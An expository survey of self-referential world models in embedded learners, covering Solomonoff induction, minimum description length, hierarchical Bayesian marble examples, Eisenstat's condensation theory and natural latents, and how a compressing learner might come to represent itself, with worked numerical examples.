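# Self-referential world models in hierarchical and compression-based learners

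## What it means to model a world that contains the modeller

A world model is the part of a learning system that predicts what the system will observe. It can be a table of frequencies, a set of physical laws or the weights of a neural network. The model is self-referential when it also represents the system that holds it. Some self-reference is hard to avoid for a learner that runs on physical hardware, because the hardware is part of the world and the learner's outputs affect its later data. For example, a heating controller that learns how a room warms and cools is learning partly about its own switching.

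An embedded learner is part of the system it models, so its world model has to include its own states and outputs. The part of the world model that represents the learner is called its self-model. The theory deals mostly with two overlapping kinds of learner. Compression-based learners look for the shortest description of their data, and hierarchical Bayesian learners infer unknown quantities at several levels of abstraction at once. Both use a few definitions from probability and the theory of computation, most of which come from work on learners that are not part of the world they model.

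### Outside the world and inside it

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) draws the contrast with two characters. The first, Alexei, plays a video game that he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pixels. His mind can hold a complete model of every game he might be playing. He may be unsure which game it is, but he knows what each sequence of presses would produce in each one. He never has to think about himself, because nothing in the game depends on how his brain works.

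Emmy, Demski and Garrabrant's example agent, is inside the world she is trying to model. Her choice of action is itself a fact about that world. She is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her, so her parts can change or break. The world may also contain other copies of her. Because she is smaller than the world, they argue, she cannot store an accurate and detailed model of it.

A short rule can generate a very large world, and Demski and Garrabrant allow that a small agent might know the true physics and the initial conditions but be able to work out their consequences only roughly. In that case, Emmy would have the right description of the world but too little computation. Alexei has both, and the standard mathematics of Bayesian learning describes Alexei because it assumes that a learner knows everything its beliefs imply.

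*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) defines precisely what it means for an agent to be inside its environment. The environment is one large computation that can simulate any algorithm, and the agent is one of the algorithms it simulates, so each step of the agent's program happens through a change in the environment's state. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule, is one such environment. A learner in it would be a patch of cells, and its only inputs would be the effects of neighbouring cells on the edge of the patch.

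### Hypotheses, mixtures and code lengths

A hypothesis is a rule that gives a probability to each possible next observation, given all the observations so far. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) includes examples at the two extremes. The hypothesis that a coin is fair gives heads probability 0.5 whatever came before, while the hypothesis that a deck of cards is in a known order gives the next card in that order probability 1 and every other card probability 0. The probability of a whole string of observations x, written H(x), is the product of the probabilities that the hypothesis gives to each observation in turn.

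A prior is a set of weights, one for each hypothesis, fixed before any data arrive and adding up to at most one. A mixture is the average of the hypotheses under those weights:

M(x) = w(H₁)·H₁(x) + w(H₂)·H₂(x) + …

Suppose a learner considers only a fair coin and a two-headed coin, with weight ½ each. Its mixture of the two gives heads a probability of ¾ on the first toss. After three heads in a row, the two-headed coin has a weight of 8/9, and the mixture gives a fourth head a probability of 17/18. The learner updates the weights by Bayes' rule and never has to decide which coin it is looking at.

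The code length of data under a model is the number of bits the model needs to record them. It equals minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gave the data, so an outcome with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits. Code lengths match probabilities in this way because both obey the same constraint. If no codeword may be the beginning of another, so that a reader can tell where each one stops, then codewords of lengths L exist exactly when the sum of all the 2^(−L) is at most one, and the probabilities of distinct outcomes also sum to at most one. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) states the modern form of this result, which is that code lengths and probabilities are interchangeable, up to rounding to whole bits.

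Good prediction is the same thing as good compression. In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald compares three strings of 10,000 binary digits. The first repeats 0001 throughout, so a one-line program can print it. The second comes from tosses of a fair coin, and almost certainly no program much shorter than the string can print it. The third has about four times as many 0s as 1s but no other pattern. A model that gives each digit a 0.2 probability of being 1 can encode this string in about 7,200 bits instead of 10,000.

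### Programs as hypotheses

The theory measures how simple a hypothesis is by the length of the program that calculates it. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that follows a finite table of rules for reading and writing symbols on a tape of unlimited length. A universal Turing machine can run any other Turing machine from a description on its tape, much as a laptop runs the software installed on it. A quantity is computable if some program can calculate it to any requested accuracy, as a short program can for π.

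The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a fixed universal machine output the object and halt. K is small for Grünwald's repeating string and close to 10,000 for his coin tosses. Changing the universal machine changes K by at most a constant that does not depend on the object, roughly the length of a translator between the two programming languages. This constant matters little for long strings but can dominate K for short ones, a weakness Hutter (2007) concedes in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*.

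A hypothesis H also has a Kolmogorov complexity, K(H), which is the length of the shortest program for its probabilities. The universal mixture, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in 1964, covers every hypothesis that a program can calculate, or at least approximate from below, and gives each one the weight 2^(−K(H)). A hypothesis with a 10-bit program gets a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program gets about a millionth. Solomonoff's own definition, which *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) sets out, is the probability that a universal machine's output begins with a string x when the machine is fed fair coin flips instead of a program. Any particular 20-bit program turns up with probability 2^(−20), so short programs again get most of the weight, and the two definitions agree up to a constant factor. No program can calculate K for every string, or the universal mixture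 exactly, so both are used as theoretical standards rather than as software.

### A guarantee that needs no true hypothesis

Every term of a mixture is zero or more, so the sum is at least as large as any one of its terms. This property is dominance:

M(x) ≥ w(H)·H(x), for every string x and every hypothesis H in the mixture.

Taking minus the base-2 logarithm of both sides turns it into a statement about code lengths:

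−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ H(x) + log₂(1/w(H)).

In the universal mixture the last term is K(H), so the mixture's code length exceeds that of any hypothesis by at most the number of bits that specify the hypothesis. This relative loss bound covers the whole string, however long, so the average excess per observation shrinks towards zero as the string grows. For a hypothesis with a 1,000-bit program, the excess over a million observations averages at most a thousandth of a bit each.

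With the two coins from before, the mixture's code length exceeds that of the better hypothesis by at most one bit. A long run of heads takes zero bits under the two-headed hypothesis and just under one bit under the mixture. If tails appears after three heads, the two-headed coin is ruled out, and the four tosses take 4 bits under the fair coin and 5 under the mixture. Grünwald reaches a similar bound by a different method, using nine candidate coins whose chances of heads run from 0.1 to 0.9. After seeing the whole string, the encoder names the coin that fits it best, which takes log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits, and then encodes the string with that coin's code. For 10,000 tosses, even the most compressible string takes about 1,500 bits, so the extra 3.2 bits are negligible.

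The derivation does not depend on where x came from. Suppose the tosses alternate between heads and tails. Neither coin is the true source, yet the mixture of the two still needs only one bit more than the fair coin does. But it also keeps giving heads a probability of ½ and never learns the alternating pattern. The guarantee is only as good as the best hypothesis in the mixture, which is why we want a mixture as wide as Solomonoff's. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) accordingly presents universal induction as a competition against every predictive strategy that a program can carry out.

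The universal mixture can predict well even when none of its hypotheses is true. Suppose a coin's chance of heads is a number that no program can calculate, so no hypothesis in the mixture states it. Laplace's rule, which gives heads a probability of (heads so far + 1)/(tosses so far + 2), is a very short program. To encode a million tosses, it needs on average only about ten bits more in total than a predictor that knows the exact chance, and the universal mixture needs at most a constant number of bits more than Laplace's rule. Hutter proves more generally that if some computable predictor's average excess per observation, relative to a predictor that knows the true probabilities, tends to zero, then the universal mixture's does too.

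The bound holds however x was produced, even when some symbols in x are an embedded learner's own outputs or other things that depend on its forecasts. But the bound compares the mixture and the hypothesis only on the string that actually occurred. It does not cover the string that would have occurred if the hypothesis had been making the forecasts.

Readers disagree about how much such a yardstick can teach us about embedded learners. A commenter on *Embedded World-Models*, the web version of one part of Demski and Garrabrant's survey, objected that ideal theories of this type rely on judgments made from outside the universe. The commenter argued that "consult all practical strategies and follow the best" is not itself a practical strategy, and that any averaging a real learner manages to do already happens inside a single program. Another reader replied that nobody can search the full game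 tree in chess, yet searching a few moves deep and then estimating the position is a decent way to play. The objection is a reasonable one against treating the universal mixture as a design, but it does not affect the inequality. The inequality still applies to real learners, because no programmable predictor can beat the mixture by more than the length of its own program.

### Realizability

Stronger guarantees require realizability, the assumption that the true data-generating process is among the learner's hypotheses and has a weight above zero. Under this assumption, Hutter's convergence theorem applies dominance again, with the true process in place of H. The mixture's expected excess code length over the true process is then at most K of that process. (*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026), like most of the literature, writes this expected excess as a Kullback–Leibler divergence.)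 The excess limits how far the mixture's predictions can be from the true ones. The distance at each step is the sum, over all possible symbols, of the squared difference between the square roots of the mixture's probability and the true probability. The expected total of these distances over the infinite future is at most K × ln 2, which is about 69 for a process with a 100-bit program. Because this total is finite, the distances must shrink to zero, so the mixture's probabilities converge to the true ones.

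Without realizability, that conclusion no longer follows in general. Demski and Garrabrant list other guarantees that are lost with it, including calibrated probabilities and sound estimates of latent variables, the unobserved quantities a model uses to explain the data. Results about action also depend on realizability. AIXI, Hutter's model of an ideal agent, uses a version of the universal mixture to choose the actions with the highest expected reward. The relative loss bound still applies to its predictions, but the existing proofs that it acts well assume that its environment is among its hypotheses.

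For a learner outside its environment, such as Alexei, the assumption that one of its hypotheses matches the true process is at worst unrealistic. For an embedded learner, the true process includes the learner itself, so one of its hypotheses has to describe the learner correctly, and it is not obvious that any can. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that an AIXI agent whose surroundings contain a second AIXI agent is in an environment outside its own hypothesis class, because that class includes only environments that programs can approximate from below. Game theorists, whose learners have to model one another, call the corresponding assumption a grain of truth.

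### Four things a learner might do about itself

"Getting the learner right" can mean at least four things, and an argument that rules out one of them may not rule out the others. A chess program can serve as an example.

The program can store a description of itself from which an engineer could rebuild it. A copy of its source code on disk is enough, and the copy need not run. Demski and Garrabrant use programs that refer to their own source code. When they write a few pages later that an agent cannot fit inside its own head, they mean that the head cannot hold a model of the agent in every detail, which is much more than its code.

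Simulating itself is more demanding, because the program has to run the description forward and reproduce each of its own steps with the time and memory left over from playing chess. A complete simulation must also reproduce the steps of the simulation itself. Similarly, if two agents each simulate the other to find out what it will do, neither finishes.

The program can predict its own future outputs by any method that identifies a move before the program makes it. If it takes its openings from a fixed table, it can look up its fifth move without simulating anything. Even a perfect simulation is not a prediction if it finishes after the move. Predictions can also be partial. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, a driver plans the route through an unfamiliar city and leaves the individual steps to her later self.

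The last problem is how to learn any of this from observation rather than have it built in. The chess program could fit a rough statistical model of its own play from the records of a thousand games, without reading its code. But even a program with a perfect copy of its code might be unable to tell, when viewing a room through a camera, which of the machines in view is running it. Demski and Garrabrant call the general problem naturalized induction. One proposal they discuss gives the learner a separate "bridging hypothesis" to connect what it knows by introspection with its model of the physical world. They note that nobody imagines babies learning this way, and they are unsure that this is the right structure.

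## How learners form several levels of description

A chess program that studies records of its own games can better predict its own moves if it tracks a few general facts, such as how readily it trades queens, as well as how often it plays each move in each position. Most positions occur only once, so the move counts alone predict very little, while the general facts also apply to positions the program has never seen. A learner can find such higher-level facts by Bayesian inference or by compression, and the two methods mostly pick out the same facts. Neither method guarantees that two learners with the same data will divide the world into the same parts, but Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) gives conditions under which they will.

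### Bags of marbles

Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007) explain hierarchical Bayesian learning with bags of black and white marbles. The data are the colours of the marbles drawn so far. The next level up is the proportion of black marbles in each bag. The level above that describes whether bags in general tend to hold one colour or a mixture. A hierarchical Bayesian model has priors that depend on higher-level variables like this one, and it learns those variables from the data too.

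Suppose each bag's share of black marbles follows a Beta(a, a) distribution, a standard family of priors for an unknown proportion. If a is 0.1, most of the probability lies near 0 and 1, so most bags hold almost entirely one colour. If a is 10, the probability lies near one half, so most bags are mixed. The learner considers only these two values and starts with them equally likely. After b black and w white marbles from a bag, the probability that the next one is black is

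(a + b)/(2a + b + w),

which is Laplace's rule when a = 1.

The learner now draws ten marbles from one bag, and all ten are black. Multiplying the successive predictions gives the probability of this under each value of a:

a = 0.1: 0.1/0.2 × 1.1/1.2 × 2.1/2.2 × … × 9.1/9.2 ≈ 0.385

a = 10: 10/20 × 11/21 × 12/22 × … × 19/29 ≈ 0.0046

The bag therefore favours a = 0.1 by about 83 to 1.

The learner then opens a new bag and draws a single white marble. The next marble from this bag is also white with probability 1.1/1.2, or about 0.92, if a = 0.1, and with probability 11/21, or about 0.52, if a = 10. Averaging over its current beliefs about a, the learner predicts white with probability 0.91. Without the first bag, it would have predicted white with probability 0.72. The first bag contained no white marbles, but it gave the learner a reason to expect marbles from the same bag to match.

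### When the general comes before the particular

Goodman, Ullman and Tenenbaum (2011) coined the phrase "blessing of abstraction" for cases in which a learner becomes sure of the general fact before it knows the particulars. In the marble example, suppose the learner draws two marbles from each of three bags and gets one black and one white every time. Each mixed pair is 5.7 times as probable under a = 10 as under a = 0.1, so the three together favour a = 10 by about 187 to 1. After six marbles, the learner is almost certain that bags are mixed but has learned hardly anything about the share of black marbles in any one bag. With a = 10, the standard deviation of that share has only fallen from 0.109 to 0.104.

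This happens because every bag provides evidence about a, while only a bag's own marbles provide direct evidence about its share. It also helps that a has only two possible values here.

Goodman, Ullman and Tenenbaum studied causal learning, which has a similar structure. In *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology*, Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen (2026) divide it into three nested problems: reasoning with a known causal model, estimating the strength of its effects, and finding out which variables affect which. An expectation about causal systems in general would sit above all three, and a learner could gather evidence for it from every system it meets. This is one possible explanation of how people infer so much from such sparse experience, which Ambuehl et al. describe as an enduring puzzle.

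The blessing of abstraction depends on how the data are spread across bags. Suppose the learner draws only one marble from each bag. That marble is black with probability ½ under both values of a, so the odds between the two values stay at 1 to 1 even after a thousand bags. The learner needs at least two marbles from the same bag to learn anything about a.

The learner fails more seriously when none of the top-level options is true. Suppose half of the bags hold a single colour and the other half hold equal numbers of both. Ten marbles from a one-colour bag favour a = 0.1 by 83 to 1. A five-five split, the strongest possible evidence for a = 10 from ten marbles, favours it by only about 11 to 1. As the learner sees more bags, it therefore becomes practically certain that a = 0.1. It then expects the second marble from a new bag to match the first with probability 0.92, when the true rate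 is 0.75. Further draws from a bag correct the error for that bag, but the learner makes the same mistake at the start of the next one.

Abstraction is useful because it speeds up learning, but that speed also lets a learner quickly become confident in a wrong generalisation. There is little evidence on how often people do this. Ambuehl and colleagues report that economists have mostly used theory to study learners with wrong causal models, while cognitive scientists have concentrated on how people learn the right ones.

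### Two-part codes

Minimum description length (MDL) chooses the model that minimises the bits for the model plus the bits for the data given the model. Grünwald's code with nine candidate coins was a two-part code of this kind. Potapov and Rodionov (2013), in *Extending Universal Intelligence Models with Formal Notion of Representation*, derive this rule from Kolmogorov complexity. They split a program that outputs the data x into an algorithm μ and the input δ that the algorithm needs:

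K(x) = minimum over μ of [length of μ + length of the shortest δ that makes μ output x]

The algorithm contains the regularities in the data, and the input contains everything the regularities leave open.

For the ten black marbles, specifying the value of a takes one bit. Encoding the marbles takes 1.38 bits if a = 0.1 and 7.76 bits if a = 10. The totals are 2.38 and 8.76 bits, so MDL selects a = 0.1.

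Bayesian inference makes the same selection whenever the code for models matches the prior. If naming a hypothesis H takes −log₂ w(H) bits, the two-part total is −log₂ [w(H)·H(x)], and the hypothesis that minimises it is the one with the highest posterior weight. By dominance, the mixture's code is never longer than the two-part code. The exact difference is

two-part length − mixture length = −log₂ (posterior weight of the selected hypothesis).

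After the ten black marbles, a = 0.1 has a posterior weight of 0.988, so the difference is less than 0.02 bits. If 1,024 hypotheses had equal posterior weights, the difference would be ten bits.

The predictions can differ much more than the code lengths. With one marble from each of a thousand bags, the two values of a remain equally likely, and the mixture predicts a match in a new bag with probability 0.72. An MDL learner that must select one value predicts either 0.92 or 0.52, depending on how it breaks the tie.

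A two-part code also has to round a bag's share of black marbles, which can be any number between 0 and 1. For n marbles, stating the share to the best precision takes about ½ log₂ n bits. Laplace's rule, which is a mixture over all the shares, gives a code length that exceeds that of the best share by about the same amount. For long strings, the code lengths of the two methods usually differ by a roughly constant number of bits.

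Potapov and Rodionov regard MDL as a rough approximation to Solomonoff's mixture. They think selecting a single model helps agents communicate and saves computation, and they call the boundary between regularity and noise somewhat arbitrary. Some of the difference between MDL and Bayesian inference is a matter of definition. The modern versions of MDL in Grünwald's tutorial also allow one-part codes, including Bayesian mixtures. An MDL user who chooses such a mixture makes the same predictions as a Bayesian but need not treat the weights as beliefs.

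### Compressing the models as well

If a learner has many similar pieces of data, such as a thousand photographs, compressing each one separately means writing down what they have in common a thousand times. Potapov and Rodionov put the common part into a single program S, which they call a representation. The learner then minimises

length of S + the sum, over all the pieces, of the shortest description of each piece given S.

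For the marbles, S would contain the value of a, the model of each bag would contain that bag's share, and the remaining bits would record the order of the colours. S describes the whole class of bags, so it is more than an extra part of the code for one bag.

Splitting the problem up this way also makes the search much shorter. If S is already fixed and ten pieces each need a 20-bit model, searching for the models one at a time means trying about ten million candidates, compared with up to 2²⁰⁰ combinations when searching for all ten at once.

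The models of the individual pieces may have regularities of their own, so the learner can compress them in turn. With two levels of model, the total length is

bits for the data given μ₁ + bits for μ₁ given μ₂ + bits for μ₂,

where μ₁ is the collection of first-level models and μ₂ is a model of that collection. The obvious procedure is to find the best μ₁ first, then the best μ₂ for it, and so on upwards. Potapov and Rodionov point out that this is not the same as minimising the total.

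Suppose there are a hundred bags, and the learner draws two black and eight white marbles from each. Its first-level code has a 1-bit codeword for "half black" and 5-bit codewords for sixteen other proportions of black, including 0.2. For a single bag, the half-black model takes 1 bit for the codeword and 10 for the marbles, or 11 bits, while the 0.2 model takes 5 + 7.2 = 12.2 bits. A learner that works from the bottom level up therefore chooses "half black" for every bag. The second level then compresses the hundred identical codewords into a few bits, so the total is a little over 1,000 bits.

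If the learner had chosen 0.2 for every bag, the second level would again have had a hundred identical codewords to compress. The marbles would have taken 722 bits, for a total of about 730. The learner that works upwards cannot find this solution later, because it passes only the models up to the next level. The bags' shared lean towards white stays in the part of the code that the first level treated as noise.

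Searching all the levels at once would find the shortest total description but usually takes too much computation. As a compromise, Potapov and Rodionov suggest keeping several candidate models at each level and selecting among them by how well they fit the other levels, an idea they take from Stephen Grossberg's adaptive resonance theory. Exact inference in a hierarchical Bayesian model avoids the error of choosing each level's model separately, because all the levels belong to one joint distribution and evidence moves both up and down. An approximate method that fits the levels one after another can still make this error.

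### From total length to the cost of a question

The shortest code can be inconvenient to use. Demski (2026), in *Condensation and relevance*, gives the example of a weather record in which sun, cloud and rain are equally common. A binary code with a separate codeword for each day takes 1.67 bits per day on average. The theoretical minimum is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, and a code can get close to it only by encoding many days together. Looking up the weather for a single day then requires decoding the whole block.

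Eisenstat's condensation scores a description by how much of it must be retrieved to answer questions, instead of by its total length. Demski's 2025 review, *Condensation*, illustrates the theory with an information desk where visitors ask one or more questions from a known list. The answers are in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of the visitor's questions, and only the amount of text fetched counts toward the score. If two questions depend on the same information, it should go in one notebook with both tags. Otherwise the clerk will fetch two copies whenever a visitor asks both questions.

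In the probabilistic version, the answers are random variables, which Eisenstat calls given variables. The notebooks are latent variables, and each has a tag, which is the set of given variables it contributes to. Together, the latents that contribute to a given variable must determine it exactly. The definition doesn't limit what a latent can represent, so one could represent the learner itself.

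Eisenstat's conditioned score for a set of questions is a sum of entropies, where the entropy of a variable is its expected code length under the best possible code. The sum covers every latent whose tag overlaps the set. Each latent adds only the entropy that remains once the latents with strictly larger tags are known, because the clerk will have fetched those too. The score is never lower than the joint entropy of the answers, and if the two are equal for every possible set of questions, the condensation is perfect.

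*Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) works through a small example. A fair coin flip determines the topic, either animals or tools. Each of three words is then picked independently from two options, "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals, and "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools. The three words contain four bits of information, one for the topic and one for each choice of word. Kirchner compares three ways of storing the words, and the table adds a fourth, a single block that contains everything.

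| How the bits are stored | Bits to read for word 1 | For words 1 and 2 | For all three words |
|---|---|---|---|
| One compressed block | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Each word separately | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Topic with a tag for words 2 and 3 only | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Topic with a tag for all three words | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Lowest possible cost | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The single block and the correctly tagged topic have the same total length, so compression gives no reason to prefer either. But only the correctly tagged topic has the lowest cost for every question.

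*Relating almost perfect condensation conditions* (2026) shows that the number of bits used beyond the minimum equals the dependence between latents that their larger-tagged latents do not account for, plus the uncertainty about the latents that remains after the answers are known. Storing each word separately takes an extra bit for words 1 and 2 because both entries include the topic. Reading the single block to answer a question about word 1 takes two extra bits because word 1 leaves the other two choices open.

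### When two learners find the same latents

A condensation is perfect when both quantities are zero for every set of questions. *A summary of condensation* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) gives the two conditions this requires. Each given variable must by itself determine every latent that contributes to it, and each latent may depend on the others only through those with larger tags. Kirchner's topic meets both conditions, since any one of the three words reveals it.

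Eisenstat's result for perfect condensations applies to two learners that have the same given variables and assign them the same joint probabilities. For any tag, if we group each learner's latents that have that tag or a larger one, each learner's group determines the other's. The learners may divide the information differently within the group, so the result does not guarantee a one-to-one match between their latents.

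For the tag "words 1 and 2", either word alone determines everything in the first learner's group. The second learner can reconstruct word 1 from one set of latents and word 2 from another, so each set also determines the first learner's group. By the condition on dependence, the two sets are independent once the latents they share are known. If two independent sources both determine a quantity, it cannot vary, so the first learner's group is fixed once the shared latents are known. These shared latents are exactly the second learner's group for words 1 and 2. Longer tags require repeating the same step.

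Perfect condensation is sometimes impossible, and Demski adds that in some cases it can't even be approximated. The usual cause is information that three variables carry jointly but no two of them share. Suppose X and Y are independent fair coin tosses and Z records whether they match. Any two of these are independent, so no latent that contributes to two of them can be a function of each one. The learner has to store all three separately, which takes three bits, although together they contain only two bits of information.

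The objectivity theorem extends the agreement result to imperfect condensations. It puts an upper limit on how much uncertainty remains about one learner's latent once a chosen group of a second learner's latents is known. This limit is a sum of errors from the steps of the argument above, which measure how far separate parts of the data fail to determine the latent and how much dependence remains between the second learner's latents once their common part is known. Gillen and Chiang explain that the group must usually be somewhat larger than in the perfect case, because some information may have ended up in neighbouring latents.

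This limit is useful only if the errors are small, so Eisenstat (2026), in *Research directions in condensation*, proposes conditions that he calls almost perfect condensation. There must not be too many latents, each latent must be recoverable nearly exactly from any large enough set of the variables it contributes to, and groups of latents must be nearly independent given what they share. If the tags of any two latents also differ by enough variables, he says the latents of two such learners should match one to one. Without this condition on tags, a small set of one learner's latents still determines each latent of the other.

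Eisenstat's example is a set of dice with unknown biases, where every observation is the sum of two rolls. If each die contributes to enough observations, and different dice contribute to sufficiently different ones, two learners will agree on the biases as latents. The bags of marbles show why the number of observations matters. After seeing a single marble, the learner still has its full bit of uncertainty about *a*, while a bag of ten black marbles leaves only about 0.09 bits. Eisenstat considers the dice somewhat artificial and asks for more natural examples.

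Some natural cases do not seem to meet Eisenstat's conditions. In a random walk, each position is a random step up or down from the previous one. A learner can describe the walk by giving its position at a time near the middle, then at a time near the middle of each half, and so on down to single steps. A second learner could choose slightly different times. Both descriptions satisfy the condition on dependence exactly, because the past and future of a random walk are independent given its present position. But no latent of one learner corresponds exactly to a latent of the other. Eisenstat expects at most that a few latents of one will nearly determine each latent of the other. He expects similar difficulties with magnets near their critical temperature, where regions of aligned atoms contain smaller regions of the same shape at every scale.

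John Wentworth and David Lorell's related theory of natural latents concerns a single latent variable instead of a whole system of them. The observed variables must be independent given the latent (mediation), and the latent must be recoverable even if any one observation is missing (redundancy). In *Natural Latents* (2025), Wentworth and Lorell give the example of 1,000 rolls of a die with an unknown bias. The rolls are independent given the bias, and any 999 of them give approximately the same estimate of it. The error bound they prove grows with the number of variables, so they get a tighter bound by treating the rolls as two blocks of 500. If two learners' latents meet both conditions exactly, with redundancy strengthened so that each observation alone determines the latent, then the latents must be equivalent. Gillen and Chiang show that this is a special case of the agreement between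 perfect condensations.

### Tests and objections

The theory defines a good set of latents but includes no method for finding one. Kirchner used the score to compare features from small language models, including GPT-2 small. Some features came from a sparse autoencoder, which finds many directions in a network's internal activity, with only a few active at a time. Others came from principal component analysis, which finds the directions with the most variation, and random directions served as a control. Kirchner turned each feature into a yes-or-no latent and tagged it with the word positions it correlated with.

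On artificial data with seven known latents, the autoencoder closed 86% of the gap between storing the raw data and the best possible score, and the other two methods did much worse. It also did best on the openings of children's stories, but by a smaller margin. Principal component analysis did best in a third test, where the model had to recognise a repeated word and the latent was which of fifty words had been repeated. The autoencoder produced separate features for individual words, each active about 2% of the time, while the principal components divided the fifty words into broad groups. On random passages from the web, none of the methods did noticeably better than storing the raw words.

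These results suggest that the score can indicate whether a method suits the structure of the data. They are not evidence that the objectivity theorem matters in practice, because Kirchner did not check whether two representations with good scores contain the same latents. Kirchner suggests training two autoencoders from different random starting points and comparing them.

An algorithmic version of the theory, which replaces the random variables with strings, has trouble even with a biased coin. *Condensation and relevance* gives the example of a coin that lands heads with probability 0.99999. If each toss is a separate question, each answer takes at least one bit to write down, so a latent for the bias saves no space. Grouping many tosses into one question solves this but brings back the large blocks that condensation was supposed to avoid. Demski tentatively suggests letting symbols have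 different lengths in bits, so that "heads" takes only a tiny fraction of a bit.

In his review, Demski also questions the rule for fetching notebooks. Several questions asked together are one longer question, and the first notebook could contain instructions for deciding which others to fetch. Under those looser rules, if storage didn't count, the arrangement that minimizes retrieval would be a separate compressed answer to every possible question, with no shared concepts. He suggests counting storage as well as retrieval. That would still leave out computation, since the clerks in his example can follow instructions of any length without penalty. An embedded learner has to do that work with its own limited hardware, so it may not be able to use the latents that require the least reading.

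## When a compact model comes to include the learner

In *Driven by Compression Progress*, Schmidhuber (2008) argues that a learner searching for short codes will develop a latent variable that represents the learner, even if nobody builds one in.

Schmidhuber's learner stores its whole history of actions, observations and rewards, and keeps trying to compress it. A compressor saves bits by creating a short internal code for whatever keeps recurring. The sun comes up every day, for example, so reusing one symbol for daylight takes fewer bits than storing the raw images each time. The learner itself is involved in every action and observation, so Schmidhuber concludes that an efficient code for the history will benefit from a symbol that stands for the learner. He adds that we could call the learner conscious whenever this symbol is active, but the argument about compression doesn't depend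 on that.

A compressor needs new bits only for what varies, so the learner's involvement in everything is a weak reason to give it a symbol. If the rim of the camera appears in the same place in every image, a few bits at the start encode it for all of them. Daylight is worth a symbol because it comes and goes, and many other things change with it. A symbol for the learner is useful only if something about the learner varies and the observations vary with it. The learner's commands are the obvious candidate.

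### How many bits the link saves

Suppose a learner sends a command of 0 or 1 at each step, and one of its sensors copies the command with 5% errors. The commands look like fair coin tosses, and they take the same number of bits whether or not the learner notices the connection. Without the connection, the sensor's readings also look like coin tosses, so 1,000 of them take 1,000 bits. With it, the learner only has to record where the errors fall. The average code length of a yes-or-no outcome with probability p is

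h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

and h(0.05) is about 0.286, so the readings take 286 bits. The link saves 714 bits.

The learner also has to encode the link itself. If it has 16 command lines, 64 sensors and 8 possible delays, specifying the combination takes 4 + 6 + 3 = 13 bits, and specifying the error rate takes about 5 more. The net saving is then 696 bits, and after about 25 steps the link has saved the roughly 18 bits needed to encode it.

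In general, the saving per step is h(share of 1s in the readings) − h(error rate), so it depends on both the learner's behavior and the link's reliability.

| Commands | Error rate | Bits for 1,000 readings without the link | With the link | Saving before the cost of stating it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half are 1 | 5% | 1,000 | 286 | 714 |
| 90% are 1 | 5% | 584 | 286 | 298 |
| All are 1 | 5% | 286 | 286 | 0 |
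| Half are 1 | 45% | 1,000 | 993 | 7 |

In the last case, an MDL learner would leave the link out, because the link saves only 7 bits and takes 18 bits to describe. The learner would need about 2,500 steps of data before the link saved as many bits as it adds. When all the commands are 1, no amount of data is enough. A learner that never varies its behaviour gains nothing by representing its commands, even if they cause nearly everything it observes. Schmidhuber gives his learner a reason to vary its commands by rewarding it in proportion to the bits it learns to save, since trying out a command can reveal new ways to save bits.

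One link is still far from being a symbol for the learner. Suppose forty sensors depend on the commands in this way, and the motor jams at step 600, breaking all forty links at once. A learner that stores the links separately has to record forty break times, at about 10 bits each. If it instead has one variable for whether the motor works, and all the links depend on it, it records the time once and saves about 390 bits, minus the bits needed to define the variable. The variable stands for something the forty sensors have in common, which is closer to what Schmidhuber means by a symbol.

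### Self-model or ordinary regularity

The 714 bits would be the same if the sensor were pointed at a lamp across the room that the learner switches by radio. Few people would call a model of that lamp, or a heating controller's model of the radiators, a self-model.

A robot that identifies its body by what follows its commands could mistake its arm's reflection in a mirror for a second arm. The reflection follows the commands as reliably as the arm does, so over a short history, predicting either one from the commands saves the same number of bits. Over a longer history, the commands fail to predict the image whenever the robot turns away or somebody covers the glass, but they still predict the readings from the sensors in the arm's joints. The shortest code is then likely to contain one arm and a rule for reflections, because the same rule also accounts for the reflections of everything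 else in the room. In that code, the image is evidence about the robot's one arm.

*No Selves, No Consciousness* (Bennett, 2026) proposes a stricter test than correlation with commands. Bennett divides a learner's history into episodes in which it intervened and episodes in which it only observed. A candidate for the learner's "first-order self" is a statement that holds in every intervention episode and in no observation episode. Bennett also proves that if a learner could do better by treating the two kinds of episode differently, even when their content is the same, it has to record which kind each one was. The mirror image fails the test because the robot sometimes moves its arm away from the mirror, and because the image moves without a command if a visitor lifts the arm in front of the mirror.

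A synchronised copy passes the test. Suppose two identical robots run the same program and receive the same picture from a ceiling camera that shows them side by side. They send the same commands at the same moments, so both arms move whenever either robot acts. "The left arm moves" and "the right arm moves" are therefore true in exactly the same episodes, and linking the commands to either arm saves the same number of bits. No further data can separate the two links while the robots stay synchronised.

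The robots could solve the problem quickly if each chose its commands by its own coin tosses. On about half of the steps, only one of the two arms would then match a given robot's command. With a 5% error rate, each such step multiplies the odds by 19 in favour of the arm that matched, so three such steps in a row favouring the same arm give odds of 6,859 to 1. The robot can therefore find out which arm is its own only if it behaves differently from its copy.

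Another response is that it doesn't matter which robot is which. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (Leuenberger, 2017) derives how much an agent in one mental state should care about the welfare of another. The weight roughly halves with each bit needed to describe the second state given the first. A perfectly synchronised copy needs no extra bits, so it counts as much as the agent itself. This may be a reasonable view of what the robot should value, but it doesn't help the robot predict what will happen to it if someone is about to switch off the robot on the left.

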